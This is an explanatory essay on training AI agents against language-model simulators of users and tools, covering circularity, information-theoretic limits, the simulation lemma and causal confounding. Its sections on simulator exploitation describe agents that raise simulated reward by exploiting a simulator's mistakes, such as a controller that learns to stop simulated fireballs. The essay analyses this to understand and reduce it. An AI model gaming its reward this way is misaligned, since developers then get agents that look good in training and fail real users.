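# Training AI agents against users and environments simulated by language models

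## How agents are trained in simulation, and why this may be circular

An AI agent here is a language model that acts over several steps. It calls a software tool, runs a command or writes to a customer, then uses the response to choose its next action. Developers teach agents to do this largely by trial and error, which requires something that responds to each action, such as a working search engine or an airline's booking system. Since about 2025, a growing number of developers have used a second language model for this purpose. It takes in the agent's action and writes the response that the real system or person might have given. The worry is that this second model has learned about booking systems only from text, and it is unclear what an agent could learn from it that was not already in the text.

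### From text to agent

Both models start with pretraining, in which a developer has a large neural network predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text and adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to make the right token more probable. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report, describes six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the largest of which was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. Part of this text came from the team's own pipelines, which produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic pretraining text. A network pretrained on this much text can continue almost any document, including the transcript of a call to an airline, but that doesn't mean it can complete a task such as getting a customer a refund.

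Reinforcement learning closes some of that gap. The model acts in an environment, which is whatever responds to its actions, and the sequence of actions and responses is called a trajectory. A checking program or another model scores the trajectory, and this score is the reward. The developer then adjusts the model's weights to make the actions in high-scoring trajectories more likely. In GRPO, a common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average.

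Zhu (2026) formalizes the loop in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. At step *t*, the agent has a task *g* and a history *h*ₜ of everything it has observed and done. Its policy π, which training changes, gives a probability for each possible action, *a*ₜ ~ π(· | *h*ₜ, *g*). The environment has a state *s*ₜ, much of which the agent may never see. The action moves the environment to a new state, *s*ₜ₊₁ ~ *p*(· | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), which produces the next observation, *o*ₜ₊₁. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. The mathematics doesn't require *p* to be the real world, so a simulator can take its place.

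### One cancellation, answered twice

Suppose a customer writes to an airline's service agent that she cannot fly to Denver on Friday and wants her money back. The agent looks up her booking and calls a cancellation tool with the booking number. If the tool belongs to the real booking system, a program finds the booking in a database and checks it against the fare conditions. It may reject the cancellation, for example if she has already flown the first leg. Otherwise it marks the ticket as cancelled, frees the seat, starts the refund and returns a record with a status, an amount and a reference number. If the agent then looks up the booking again, it finds the ticket cancelled, because the call changed the database.

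A language model simulating an airline desk has no actual booking to change. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*. Their agent requested the profile of a customer with the user name nina_cho_7712, but the sample conversation in the simulator's prompt contained no such request. In its written reasoning, the simulator identified the gap, used what the reservation details had already established, and concluded that the other fields could "be filled with plausible data". It then produced a record with an address in New York, a date of birth, a credit card and a reservation. If the agent then tried to cancel that reservation, a simulator would make up the refund in the same way, giving a plausible amount in the right format without drawing on any actual account.

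*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba on models built specifically to simulate environments, defines the simulator as a function that predicts the next observation from a prompt *c*, the history and the latest action. In Zhu's notation, that is *ô*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*c*, *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ). The state *s*ₜ is no longer an input, so the simulator has to get the contents of the real system's database from the prompt, infer them from the conversation or make them up.

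Good prompting makes a simulator somewhat stricter. The simulator in *SynthTools* (2025) first checks the parameters of a call and, if one is wrong, returns an error message with the status code a web server would use. If the parameters are valid, it composes an output, which it must derive from the developer's data about the system if any were supplied. Such a simulator would reject a cancellation without a booking number, but it would have no basis for refusing to cancel the partly flown ticket unless someone had written in the prompt that the first leg had been flown.

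### What the simulator replaces

A language model can also play the customer. In one of *K2-Horizon*'s pipelines, a simulated user answers the agent's questions, and some versions of each task leave out one to three key details, perhaps a booking number, so that the agent has to ask. The simulated user runs in a separate session with the usual roles swapped, so the model writes the assistant turns and receives the agent's replies as user messages. It never receives the agent's reasoning or tool calls, which a real customer wouldn't see either.

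The simulator writes the list of results when it stands in for a search engine, and what the terminal or screen would show after each command or click when it stands in for a whole computer. *Qwen-AgentWorld* covers seven domains, including single tool calls, web search, a Linux terminal, a phone and a desktop. For the graphical ones, it describes the elements on the screen in text instead of producing an image.

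A role-playing simulator is a general chat model instructed to play the user or environment. Li, Inan and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini this way for their reinforcement learning. A fine-tuned simulator is a model trained further on records of real users or environments. The Qwen team used more than 10 million recorded interactions with real environments. *GTM* (2025) fine-tuned a far smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, to imitate tools in general, but had to fine-tune it again for kernel optimisation, a specialised field whose tools it could not simulate directly.

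People easily confuse these arrangements with another, in which a language model writes the booking system as a program that a computer then runs. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes the two by whether the state changes in the language model's own output or in executed code that a language model wrote. *K2-Horizon* does both. For domains such as flight booking, a model designs a database, fills it, and writes the Python functions the agent uses to access it. For each task, the reference solution must then run, and the verifier must accept the resulting database and reject the initial one. In this kind of environment, a cancelled ticket stays cancelled. A model may still have invented the fare rules, but the computer applies them exactly on every call. The word "simulator" is best kept for the other case, where the language model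 writes each response itself.

### Why developers simulate

Some developers of large models say that they train agents in simulation. The Chinese company Moonshot AI says on the page introducing its Kimi K2 model that agents "interact with simulated environments and user agents" to produce the model's training data, using both real and synthetic tools. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), reading notes on the model's technical report, a tool simulator provides speed and scale, while real sandboxes, which are isolated computers that run code, provide verification. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulated user that refines its requests over several turns and asks follow-up questions about intermediate results.

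Agents can also learn from simulated experience by imitation instead of through rewards. The K2 Team includes conversations with simulated tools in a late stage of next-token training, so the agent learns to imitate them. Li, Inan and colleagues use both imitation and rewards. In one of their pipelines, a single model writes a whole trajectory in one pass, including the turns of the user, agent and tool. In the other, the agent acts and gets responses it may not expect.

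Developers train agents in simulation partly because other environments are difficult to build and run. *K2-Horizon* uses simulated tools because live servers are "rate-limited and unstable at scale", and trial and error multiplies the number of calls. Li, Inan and colleagues write that building a separate environment for every task is "heavy, brittle, and limits progress". Safety is another reason, since no airline will let a half-trained agent cancel real tickets. The Qwen team's examples of cases where real execution is infeasible include irreversible operations, proprietary systems and systems with no public implementation.

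But the Qwen team's section on why anyone should simulate an environment that already exists is headed "Not for Cost Reduction, but as a Complementary Axis for Pushing the Frontier". Besides scale, the team values control. A developer can instruct the simulator to run out of disk space at a chosen moment, so that a software package downloads completely but fails to unpack, or to return half of a search result, so that the agent must request the rest. Real systems produce such problems too rarely for agents to learn much from them. The team claims that agents trained on these planned difficulties can overtake agents trained only in real environments. This is a claim about transfer, meaning that simulated training improves performance with real tools or real people, and only tests outside the simulation can settle it.

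### The circularity objection

Low cost and convenience don't answer the worry that training in simulation is circular, which in its strongest form runs as follows. Every response a simulator writes depends on its weights, its prompt and a random draw among likely tokens. The weights come from text, and the random draw adds no facts about how, say, an airline's booking system works. If the prompt holds only what another language model wrote, then everything the agent can learn about booking systems was already in text before the training began. The reward adds nothing if it comes from the same source, as it did when Li, Inan and colleagues had o4-mini both simulate the environment and judge whether the agent had completed its task.

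More practice does not correct a simulator's errors. Suppose the airline decided last month to send all partly flown tickets to a human desk. A simulator whose pretraining ended before then still grants the refund immediately. The agent learns to promise refunds and receives full reward, and after a million simulated cancellations it is more likely to make this mistake than it was at the start. Reinforcement learning is good at finding whatever raises the reward, including a simulator's mistakes. Raising the score through those mistakes, with no gain in the real environment, is called simulator exploitation. On this view, the closed loop can make an agent worse at handling the real environment, as well as waste computing time.

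In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) make the best-known case for the general principle behind this, though they do not discuss language models that simulate software tools. They argue that an agent must test what it has learned from human text against the world, or it will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". They suggest that an agent trained on the thought of 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and getting past Newton took experiments. They apply the same standard to rewards. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was good, but an expert who has only read the recipe is making a prediction. A language model that grades a simulated cancellation is also judging without seeing a real outcome, and it may lack the expert's knowledge.

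Two of Silver and Sutton's own main examples, however, learned without contact with the physical world. AlphaProof, a system that proves theorems, started from around a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with formal proving software. AlphaZero found new strategies in chess and Go by playing against itself. Both could learn this way because exact rules determined the result of every move. Silver and Sutton also welcome learned models of the world, provided that continued interaction keeps correcting them. Their argument is therefore against environments whose errors are never corrected. A language model that makes up the contents of an airline's database as it goes is such an environment, unless someone takes precautions.

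People who build simulators concede a good part of this. Li, Inan and colleagues describe their synthetic trajectories as "bounded by the synthesizer's semantic correctness". The Qwen team warns that simulating a real search engine risks planting plausible falsehoods that the agent later treats as true. Simulator builders can reply, as Zhu points out, that the text a language model learns from is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences, and that predicting it may teach the model a good deal about how environments respond. That raises the limit on what a simulator can pass on but does not remove it.

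### Three meanings of "new"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "new", which covers three situations. Here, a simulator "knows" a fact if its responses reflect that fact when it plays its part. A model that can state the fare rules on request but doesn't apply them when acting as the booking system does not know them in this sense.

Some of what an agent learns in simulation may be knowledge the simulator already has. For example, a half-trained agent calls the cancellation tool without a booking number, gets an error, and learns to ask the customer for the number first. Training has moved that knowledge from the simulator to the agent, which is no more circular than a pupil learning from a teacher. This kind of transfer may be most of what a weak agent needs.

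An agent may also learn something that follows from what the simulator knows but that nobody has worked out. For example, an airline might refund nothing on its cheapest fare, let any passenger upgrade, and refund the more expensive fare minus a small fee. A passenger who upgrades before cancelling would then recover money that they would lose by cancelling directly. Each rule may be in the simulator's prompt without the combination being written down anywhere, but an agent can find it by trying enough sequences of actions. Similarly, AlphaZero found strategies that follow from the rules of chess but aren't stated in them. This kind of learning depends on the simulator's fidelity, which is how closely its responses match those of the real system. If the simulator applies the upgrade rule on one turn but not the next, the agent will learn a trick that fails with the real airline or miss one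 that works.

Some facts are unknown to both the agent and the simulator. For example, the real system may sometimes report a timeout after it has cancelled the ticket, so that a second attempt causes a second charge. Real customers who are told there is no refund may also behave in ways that no transcript on the internet records. A simulator might produce the timeout by chance, but nothing would distinguish it from the many simulated faults that the real system doesn't have.

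The circularity objection holds for this last kind of learning. It fails when the simulator already encodes the lesson. When the lesson is implied by what the simulator encodes, whether the objection holds depends on how consistently the simulator's outputs reflect that information.

Facts that neither model knows have to enter the training loop from outside. Outside information means any facts about the real world that enter other than through the simulating model's pretraining text, such as answer keys, logs of real systems, and checks that a computer actually executes. Training uses it more often than descriptions of the method suggest. The Qwen team's 10 million recorded interactions are outside information. Li, Inan and colleagues write that language models can simulate an environment without access to its data or interfaces, but their simulator's prompt contained the full tool specification,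 the response format and one reference trajectory. Their service-desk experiments also drew on a set of about 5,000 trajectories that match the airline and retail desks of a benchmark called τ-bench, and they tested the agent on the same two desks in that benchmark's successor. If such an agent improves, the improvement may come from what the simulator learned in pretraining, from those 5,000 examples, or from both.

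## What a simulator can and cannot teach in principle

The circularity objection has an exact counterpart in information theory, the data-processing inequality. Processing data cannot add information about its source. This theorem applies to agents that learn in simulation, but it rules out too little to prove the objection.

### The data-processing inequality

Let *W* be some facts about the world, such as how one airline's booking system behaves, and let *X* be a body of text that depends on those facts. Let *Y* be anything a computer produces from *X*, with or without random draws, as long as it never consults *W* again. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state the inequality for this case as

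*I*(*Y*; *W*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *W*).

The letter *I* stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose an airline is equally likely to charge its cancellation fee per ticket or per passenger, and the text describing the fee is right 90% of the time. The text carries about 0.53 bits about how the fee is charged. A program that reads only the text can summarise it, generate debates about it or simulate a million cancellations, but its output will still carry at most 0.53 bits, and it will correctly guess how the fee is charged at most 90% of the time.

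In simulated training the chain runs

world → text → simulator → trajectories → policy,

and if each stage drew only on the one before it, the policy could never hold more information about the world than the simulator does. Real training has two further inputs. The agent starts from pretrained weights of its own, which may hold things the simulator lacks, and outside information often enters as well. Write *S* for the simulator's weights, π₀ for the agent's starting weights, *E* for all the outside information and π for the trained policy. The inequality becomes

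*I*(*W*; π) ≤ *I*(*W*; *S*, π₀, *E*).

This holds only if *E* is broad enough to include even a developer's decision to keep one training run over another after trying both on the real tool.

Suppose *S*, π₀ and *E* are identical for two airlines, but one airline's system sometimes reports a timeout after it has already cancelled the ticket. Training then produces the same distribution over policies for both, so no amount of simulated practice can teach the agent to retry after a timeout at one airline but not at the other. The inequality implies that training cannot distinguish two environments that left the same traces in its inputs.

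The inequality allows the trained policy to hold far more information about the world than π₀ did, because information in the simulator can transfer to the agent. It also doesn't limit how much the agent's performance can improve, because mutual information measures the amount of information, not its usefulness. One bit recording which of two calls works better may raise the success rate by fifty percentage points, while thousands of bits about airport codes are useless to an agent that handles refunds. A model's weights can also contain a fact that the model doesn't use when it acts. Training it to use that fact raises its success rate without changing the right-hand side of the inequality.

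### One cancellation tool, with numbers

Suppose the real cancellation tool succeeds 30% of the time if the agent calls it directly and 80% of the time if the agent checks the fare rules first. The untrained agent calls the tool directly in 90% of attempts, so its real success rate is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 80% = 35%.

If this agent trains in an accurate simulator, direct calls will also succeed 30% of the time there and checked calls 80%. GRPO compares each attempt with its group's average, which is about 35% at first. Direct calls average five points below that and checked calls 45 points above it, so training makes checking more likely until the agent does it nearly every time and succeeds 80% of the time. The agent's success rate more than doubles without any use of the real tool, because the simulator's weights already implied both rates.

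Training also depends on how often the agent checks at the start. If it checks one time in ten, 57% of groups of eight attempts will contain at least one checked call. If it checks one time in a thousand, fewer than 1% will, and training will have almost no checked calls to compare with unchecked ones. The simulator's exact success rates matter less. A simulator with rates of 50% for unchecked calls and 60% for checked calls would be wrong about both, but it would still train the agent to check first, which succeeds 80% of the time with the real tool.

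Now suppose that in the simulator the direct call succeeds 90% of the time and the checked call 85%. This reverses the real order, and given enough trials, training settles on the direct call. The simulated success rate rises from 89.5% to 90%, while the real one falls from 35% to 30%. Even a million simulated direct calls would only measure the simulator's 90% to within a tenth of a percentage point. They wouldn't show how often the direct call succeeds with the real airline.

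Twenty real calls would expose the error. If a developer makes twenty direct calls on a test account and six succeed, the probability of that result is about 19% if the true success rate is 30%, and about two in ten billion if it is 90%. The result therefore favours 30% over 90% by roughly 930 million to one. Even a developer who had given odds of a million to one that the simulator's 90% was right should now reject that figure. Twenty calls barely distinguish 30% from 35%, but the agent doesn't need that distinction to choose correctly. Once the simulator's success rate for direct calls is lowered to 30%, the checked call does better there, at 85%. An agent trained in the corrected simulator will learn to use the checked call, which succeeds 80% of the time in reality.

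### What computation adds

The accurate simulator in this example only passed on two numbers, but simulated practice can also produce conclusions that nobody has drawn before. The rules of chess and AlphaZero's learning algorithm take little space to write down, but Finzi and colleagues point out that its trained weights hold megabytes of knowledge about openings, tactics and the relative value of pieces. The data-processing inequality seems to rule out such new conclusions, because it uses Shannon's measure of information, by which this knowledge adds nothing to the rules.

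They trace the puzzle to Shannon's assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer would know every consequence of the rules of chess as soon as it learned them, so it would gain nothing by playing. Anyone else who knows the rules can still learn from the results of thousands of hours of play.

Their measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing time can extract from data. It is defined using all programs that can assign probabilities to some data *X* within a fixed running time *T*. *P*\* is the program that minimizes the sum of its own length and the expected number of bits needed to encode *X* with its help. The length of *P*\* is the epiplexity of *X*, and the remaining bits are what looks random to the learner.

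By this measure, computation can create information, though not always the useful kind. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the outcome of elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that update by a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. Each row had 64 cells and was updated 48 times. The models learned to predict rule 15 almost at once, so there was little to extract. They never learned to predict rule 30. On rule 54, their predictions kept improving throughout training, and they learned a lot of structure. All three rules are about equally short and take the same amount of computation to run.

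This answers the claim that a closed loop can teach nothing, but it does not justify unlimited simulation. A model trained on rule 54 learns the structure of rule 54. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much a model learns from data and does not guarantee that what it learns will help with any particular task elsewhere. Likewise, an agent that practises long enough at a simulated airline will learn the structure of that simulation, including the parts that no real airline shares.

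People also learn without new observations. In 2024 the psychologist Tania Lombrozo described this as "learning by thinking", in which people learn by explaining something to themselves or imagining it. They already have the premises but have not yet put them into a form they can use. The passenger in the earlier example could work out the trick of upgrading a ticket before cancelling it by reasoning from the airline's published rules.

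In reinforcement learning, the idea dates from around 1990, when Richard Sutton proposed a design called Dyna. A Dyna agent uses each real step both to adjust its policy and to update a model of what each action leads to. Between real steps, it trains on imagined steps drawn from the model, so it learns much more from limited real experience. The inequality still holds, since the imagined steps add no facts. But each real step does add some, and it also corrects the model that generates the next imagined steps, whereas a language model with frozen weights that simulates an airline gets no such correction.

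AlphaZero needed no correction from outside its simulator, because its simulator was the game itself. If its search found a bizarre sacrifice that won, the sacrifice was sound against that opponent. When an agent finds a bizarre sequence of calls that gets a refund from a simulated airline, it may have discovered a consequence of the fare rules or a mistake by the language model, and further play inside the simulator cannot show which. Opponents are also unusually easy to simulate in chess. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a strategy that works against best play works against every opponent, so AlphaZero could practise against itself. Customers have no equivalent of best play, so simulated customers have to resemble real ones.

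Self-play from known rules therefore supports the claim that computation can turn a description of an environment into skill if the description is correct. A separate theorem covers how wrong the description can be before the skill stops carrying over.

### How far a one-step error can reach

The simulation lemma bounds the error an imperfect simulator can introduce into estimates of how good a policy is. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the lemma to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, who published it in 2002.

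The lemma needs a few definitions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and a reward *t* steps ahead counts for γ*ᵗ* of its face value, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. The value *V* of a policy is its expected total reward after this discounting. It can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon: 10 steps for γ = 0.9, and 100 for γ = 0.99. Let ε_R be the largest error in the simulator's average reward for one step. Let ε_T be the largest error in its probabilities for what happens next, added up over all possible outcomes, so that moving 1% of the probability from one outcome to another gives ε_T = 0.02. If *V̂* is the policy's value in the simulator, then with the constants that Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use for the original result,

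|*V* − *V̂*| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

The worst-case error in a policy's estimated value grows in proportion to the horizon when the simulator gets rewards wrong, and with the square of the horizon when it gets the next state wrong. Suppose a simulator has perfect rewards but assigns 1% of the probability to the wrong next states at every step. Over an effective horizon of 10, it can misjudge a policy's value by up to 0.9 out of a possible 10. Over a horizon of 100, the bound is 99 out of 100, which is almost no guarantee.

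Lobel and Parr showed that this is too gloomy. The usual proof lets the simulator misplace a fresh 1% at every step without end, until it has misplaced more probability than exists. They instead tracked the overlap between the real and the simulated distribution of situations. At least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − ε_T/2)*ᵗ* of it remains after *t* steps. This gives

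|*V* − *V̂*| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

For the same simulator, the bound is now about 0.83 out of 10 at the short horizon and about 50 out of 100 at the long one.

The bound can't be tightened further, because Lobel and Parr also constructed a case that reaches it exactly. In an airline version of that case, the real session stays open and earns a reward at every step, while the simulated session has a 1% chance of ending permanently at each step. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this that progress has to come from how developers train their simulators, since further analysis of the gap can't improve the bound.

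A developer usually wants to choose a policy, which is harder than scoring one. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in the simulator can fall short of the best policy in reality by at most twice the bound, because the loss can't exceed the simulator's error on the chosen policy plus its error on the best one. In the cancellation example, the simulator put success at 90% for the direct call and 85% for the checked call, but the real rates were 30% and 80%. Choosing the direct call therefore lost 50 points of real success. The limit was 60 + 5 = 65 points, and the loss was smaller because the simulator overrated both calls and put them 5 points apart.

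Most agent tasks give a single reward at the end, for success or failure. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) shows that for such a task with *H* steps, the error in a policy's estimated success rate is at most ε_eval + min{1, *H*ε_sim}, where ε_eval is the error in judging the final result and ε_sim is the share of probability the simulator misplaces at each step. With 20 tool calls and a 1% error per call, the estimate can be off by up to 20 percentage points even if the final result is judged perfectly. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate can then give a true success rate up to 40 points below that of the best policy available.

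Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, apply the lemma directly to agents that practise against a language model. They prove that an update to the policy improves real performance whenever the simulated gain is larger than two penalties, one for how far the update moves the policy and one for the simulator's errors. With rewards of at most 1, the second penalty is

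2(ε_R/(1 − γ) + 2γε_P/(1 − γ)²),

where ε_P is the share of probability misplaced in one step, or half of ε_T. Their term for ε_P is twice as large as the original lemma requires. At an effective horizon of 10 and a 1% error, the simulated gain would have to exceed 3.6 out of 10. At a horizon of 100 the penalty comes to 396, and no policy can gain more than 100.

Chen and colleagues write that training on a modest number of real trajectories can make both errors very small. But their theorem defines the errors as the worst case over every possible situation and action, which nobody can measure for a web shop or an airline. They directly measured only the quality of 100 sampled trajectories, which a language model scored from 0 to 2. The theorem is sound and shows the right dependence on errors and horizon, but it doesn't prove that any simulator now in use is accurate enough. An agent may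 also do well with a simulator that has large worst-case errors, since those errors may lie in situations the agent never meets. How quickly errors accumulate when language models simulate long sessions has to be measured.

### Why training finds the errors

Small simulator errors do more harm when an agent searches for high scores than when it encounters the errors at random. A high simulated score can come from a good action or from an overestimate, and the search selects for both. The more options the agent searches, the larger the overestimate tends to be. Suppose it can choose among 100 ways of handling a cancellation, each of which really succeeds half the time, and the simulator's success rates differ from the truth by random amounts with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The highest simulated success rate among the 100 will typically be about 75%. With 10,000 ways, it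 will typically be about 88%, even though the real success rate is still 50%.

Training also takes the agent to places where the simulator is weak. The 2022 survey gives a second form of the simulation lemma with two terms, one for the model's own bias and one for the distance between the policy under evaluation and the policy that collected the model's data. Reinforcement learning increases that distance by design. A language model has seen many accounts of ordinary cancellations and few of anyone calling the tool six times in a row with the fields swapped. (Even the ordinary accounts may mislead about what causes what, which is a separate problem.)

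The best-known case is from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a video game where monsters across a room throw fireballs and the player tries to stay alive for up to 2,100 time steps. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play, then used them to train one network to compress each image into 64 numbers and another to predict the next compressed image and whether the player dies. They then evolved a controller with 1,088 parameters using only the predicted game. In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, and it could also move so that a fireball went out as it began to form, but these tricks didn't work in the real game.

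Ha and Schmidhuber used a setting called temperature to adjust how randomly the model sampled from its predicted outcomes. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game, where a player acting at random survives 210 steps on average.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
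| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controller that scored almost perfectly in the model did worse than random play in the real game. At the lowest temperature, the model stopped producing fireballs whatever the player did, so the controller could score well with little need to exploit the model's flaws, and it learned nothing about avoiding fireballs. More randomness made the model harder to exploit and the simulated game harder to survive, and the skills the controller learned there transferred to the real game. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller beat the best published score at the time, 820, even though the model could not reliably keep track of the number of monsters.

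This success depended on the real game both for the 10,000 games the model learned from and for choosing the temperature. The scores inside the model were best at the lowest temperature, and only the scores from the real game, in the right-hand column of the table, show that 1.15 was best.

Ha and Schmidhuber's controller could also read the model's internal state, an advantage that language-model agents usually lack. An agent that talks to a simulated airline receives only text, though it can still try to steer the simulator with what it writes.

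*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a good enough model could avoid the problem altogether. It calls a simulator exploitable if there are two policies where one scores higher in the simulator and the other scores higher in the real environment. It proves that every simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the real environment does, or all policies score the same in one of the two. The proof covers any set of policies in which the agent can vary the probabilities of its actions slightly in every direction. The result still holds when the agent is restricted to nearly optimal policies.

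An exploitable simulator can still teach an agent the best policy. Suppose half the customers hold unused tickets and half hold partly flown ones. In reality, checking the fare rules first raises the success rate by 10 percentage points for unused tickets and 50 for partly flown ones, but in the simulator these figures are swapped. The simulator is exploitable because it makes checking only unused tickets look better than checking only partly flown ones, when it is really worse. Yet the best policy in both worlds is to check every time, and an agent that trains to the end will find it. The wrong ranking does harm if training stops early or if the agent can make only one kind of check. The theorem also assumes a finite number of situations, all fully visible to the agent, and a conversation with an airline does not fit those assumptions.

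The same paper gives a more practical version that ignores disagreements smaller than a tolerance ε. If δ is the largest share of probability that the simulator misplaces in one step, then simulator and reality cannot disagree by more than ε in both directions as long as the effective horizon stays below √(ε/δ). With a 1% error and a tolerance of one unit of reward, that allows about 10 steps, which an exact formula in the paper raises to 11. To double the horizon at the same tolerance, a developer has to cut the simulator's error to roughly a quarter of its original size.

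Some older methods are designed to keep the agent away from the errors instead. MOReL, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes, turns every transition where the model's uncertainty is high into a dead end, so the agent has no reason to go there. This works only if the model's uncertainty is a good guide to its mistakes. If a simulator wrongly gives the direct call 90% with low uncertainty, MOReL would not block that call.

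The alternative is to use the agent's own behaviour to find the simulator's errors. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber recommend repeating a cycle in which the controller plays the real game, the model learns from the recordings, and the controller practises in the improved model. An agent that has come to prefer the direct call will make direct calls to the real tool, and those calls will reveal the 30%. This tends to expose overestimates but not underestimates. If a simulator wrongly put the checked call at 20%, the agent would never use it, and real runs of the trained policy would confirm the 30% for direct calls and leave the better option untried. To address this, Ha and Schmidhuber suggest encouraging curiosity by rewarding the controller, in the real game, for reaching situations that the model predicts badly.

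## What text tells a simulator about the effects of actions

Much of the text a simulator learns from describes what happened after somebody chose to act. People usually act for a reason, and if the text omits it, a helpful action can look harmful.

### Seeing a restart and making one

Statisticians use different notation for observing an action and for intervening to take it. *P*(outcome | action) is the share of cases with a given outcome among those where the action was taken, and anyone with enough records can calculate it. *P*(outcome | do(action)) is the share that would have that outcome if the action were taken in every case. The two are equal when nothing that affects the outcome also affects the choice of action. A randomised experiment guarantees this by assigning the action at random.

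An agent in training needs the second kind of probability, because it will try actions that the people in the records would not have taken in the same situations. Li and colleagues call the simulator's role "explicitly counterfactual" in their survey, because it has to predict what would change if the agent took the action.

Suppose a company records 100 severe and 100 mild server faults. Its administrators restart 80 of the servers with severe faults and 20 of those with mild ones, and leave the rest alone.

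| Fault | Restarted | Of these, recovered | Left alone | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Mild | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| All | 100 | 50 (50%) | 100 | 68 (68%) |

Restarting helps with both kinds of fault. But if the incident reports omit the severity, a reader has only the bottom row, where restarted servers recover 50% of the time and untouched ones 68%. The restart looks harmful because administrators mostly used it on servers that were already in bad shape. Severity here is a confounder, a factor that affects both the choice of action and the outcome. To find the real effect, one has to weight each kind of fault by how common it is, not by how often it led to a restart:

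*P*(recovers | do(restart)) = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 90% = 65%

*P*(recovers | do(leave alone)) = 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 80% = 50%

A simulator that reproduced the reports accurately would train an agent never to restart. The trained agent would succeed 68% of the time in simulation but only 50% of the time on the real servers. That is worse than the administrators whose reports the simulator learned from, who succeeded 59% of the time.

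### When the reports do give the severity

Adding the severity to the reports doesn't automatically solve the problem. Suppose each report ends with a diagnosis that states the severity, so a language model trained on the reports learns all four recovery rates correctly. An agent then restarts a simulated server before anyone has diagnosed the fault. In the reports, 80% of restarted servers turned out to have severe faults, so a simulator that continues the text in the usual way will make this fault severe 80% of the time. In effect, the agent's choice changes a fault that the server supposedly already had. The restart then succeeds in 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50% of runs, the same misleading figure as before.

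Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this kind of error a delusion. They studied what happens when a sequence model, which predicts the next item in a series as language models do, imitates an expert. In their smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which is which and always opens the right one, so every box opened in the records contains the prize. A model trained on these records, which don't give the prize's location, picks a box at random and then predicts the prize with certainty, although its real chance is one half. The error comes from treating the model's own choice as evidence of the prize's location, which only the expert knew.

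The remedy is to treat the action as an intervention, which can change what happens later but reveals nothing about what was there before. If θ is the hidden fact, *a* the action and *o* the outcome, then

*P*(*o* | do(*a*)) = Σ_θ *P*(*o* | θ, *a*) *P*(θ).

The calculation for the servers had the same form, with severity as θ.

Over many steps the error can compound. Ortega and colleagues modelled an imperfect expert playing five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. When the model imitated the expert for 20 rounds and treated its own past choices as evidence, two of three runs settled on a wrong machine. All three runs ended on the best machine when the model treated those choices as interventions instead.

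That analysis concerns models that choose actions, but it also applies to a simulator, because the agent's restart appears in the text where an administrator's would. The analysis depends on a hidden factor that the people in the records could see and the simulator cannot. If earlier log lines already show a failing disk, the restart adds little information about the fault. A developer can also set the hidden factor in advance by choosing the severity at random and writing it into the simulator's prompt, where the agent cannot read it. If the simulator follows its prompt, the restart then succeeds 65% of the time. But the developer has to know that severity matters and roughly how common severe faults are.

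Fine-tuned simulators can avoid this problem. According to Li and colleagues, some developers collect training records by letting agents explore the real environment at random, which makes each recorded action a small experiment on its effects. By contrast, Ortega and colleagues warn that a model retrained on text it generated will only confirm its delusions.

### Other people's experiments

Much of what people write is better evidence about the effects of actions than incident reports that omit severity. Manual writers explain that a restart clears the memory but cannot repair a disk. Researchers publish randomised trials, and programmers post logs in which they try one fix, undo it and try another. Error messages are perhaps the clearest case. If a tool rejects every call without a booking number, regardless of who makes the call or why, a record of one rejection is about as good as an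 experiment.

Researchers have disagreed about whether a model can learn about causes from such text. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal inference, argued that a system fitted to observed data learns only associations, whatever objective it optimises. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that learning passively isn't the same as learning from observational data, because a passive learner can read about the results of other people's experiments.

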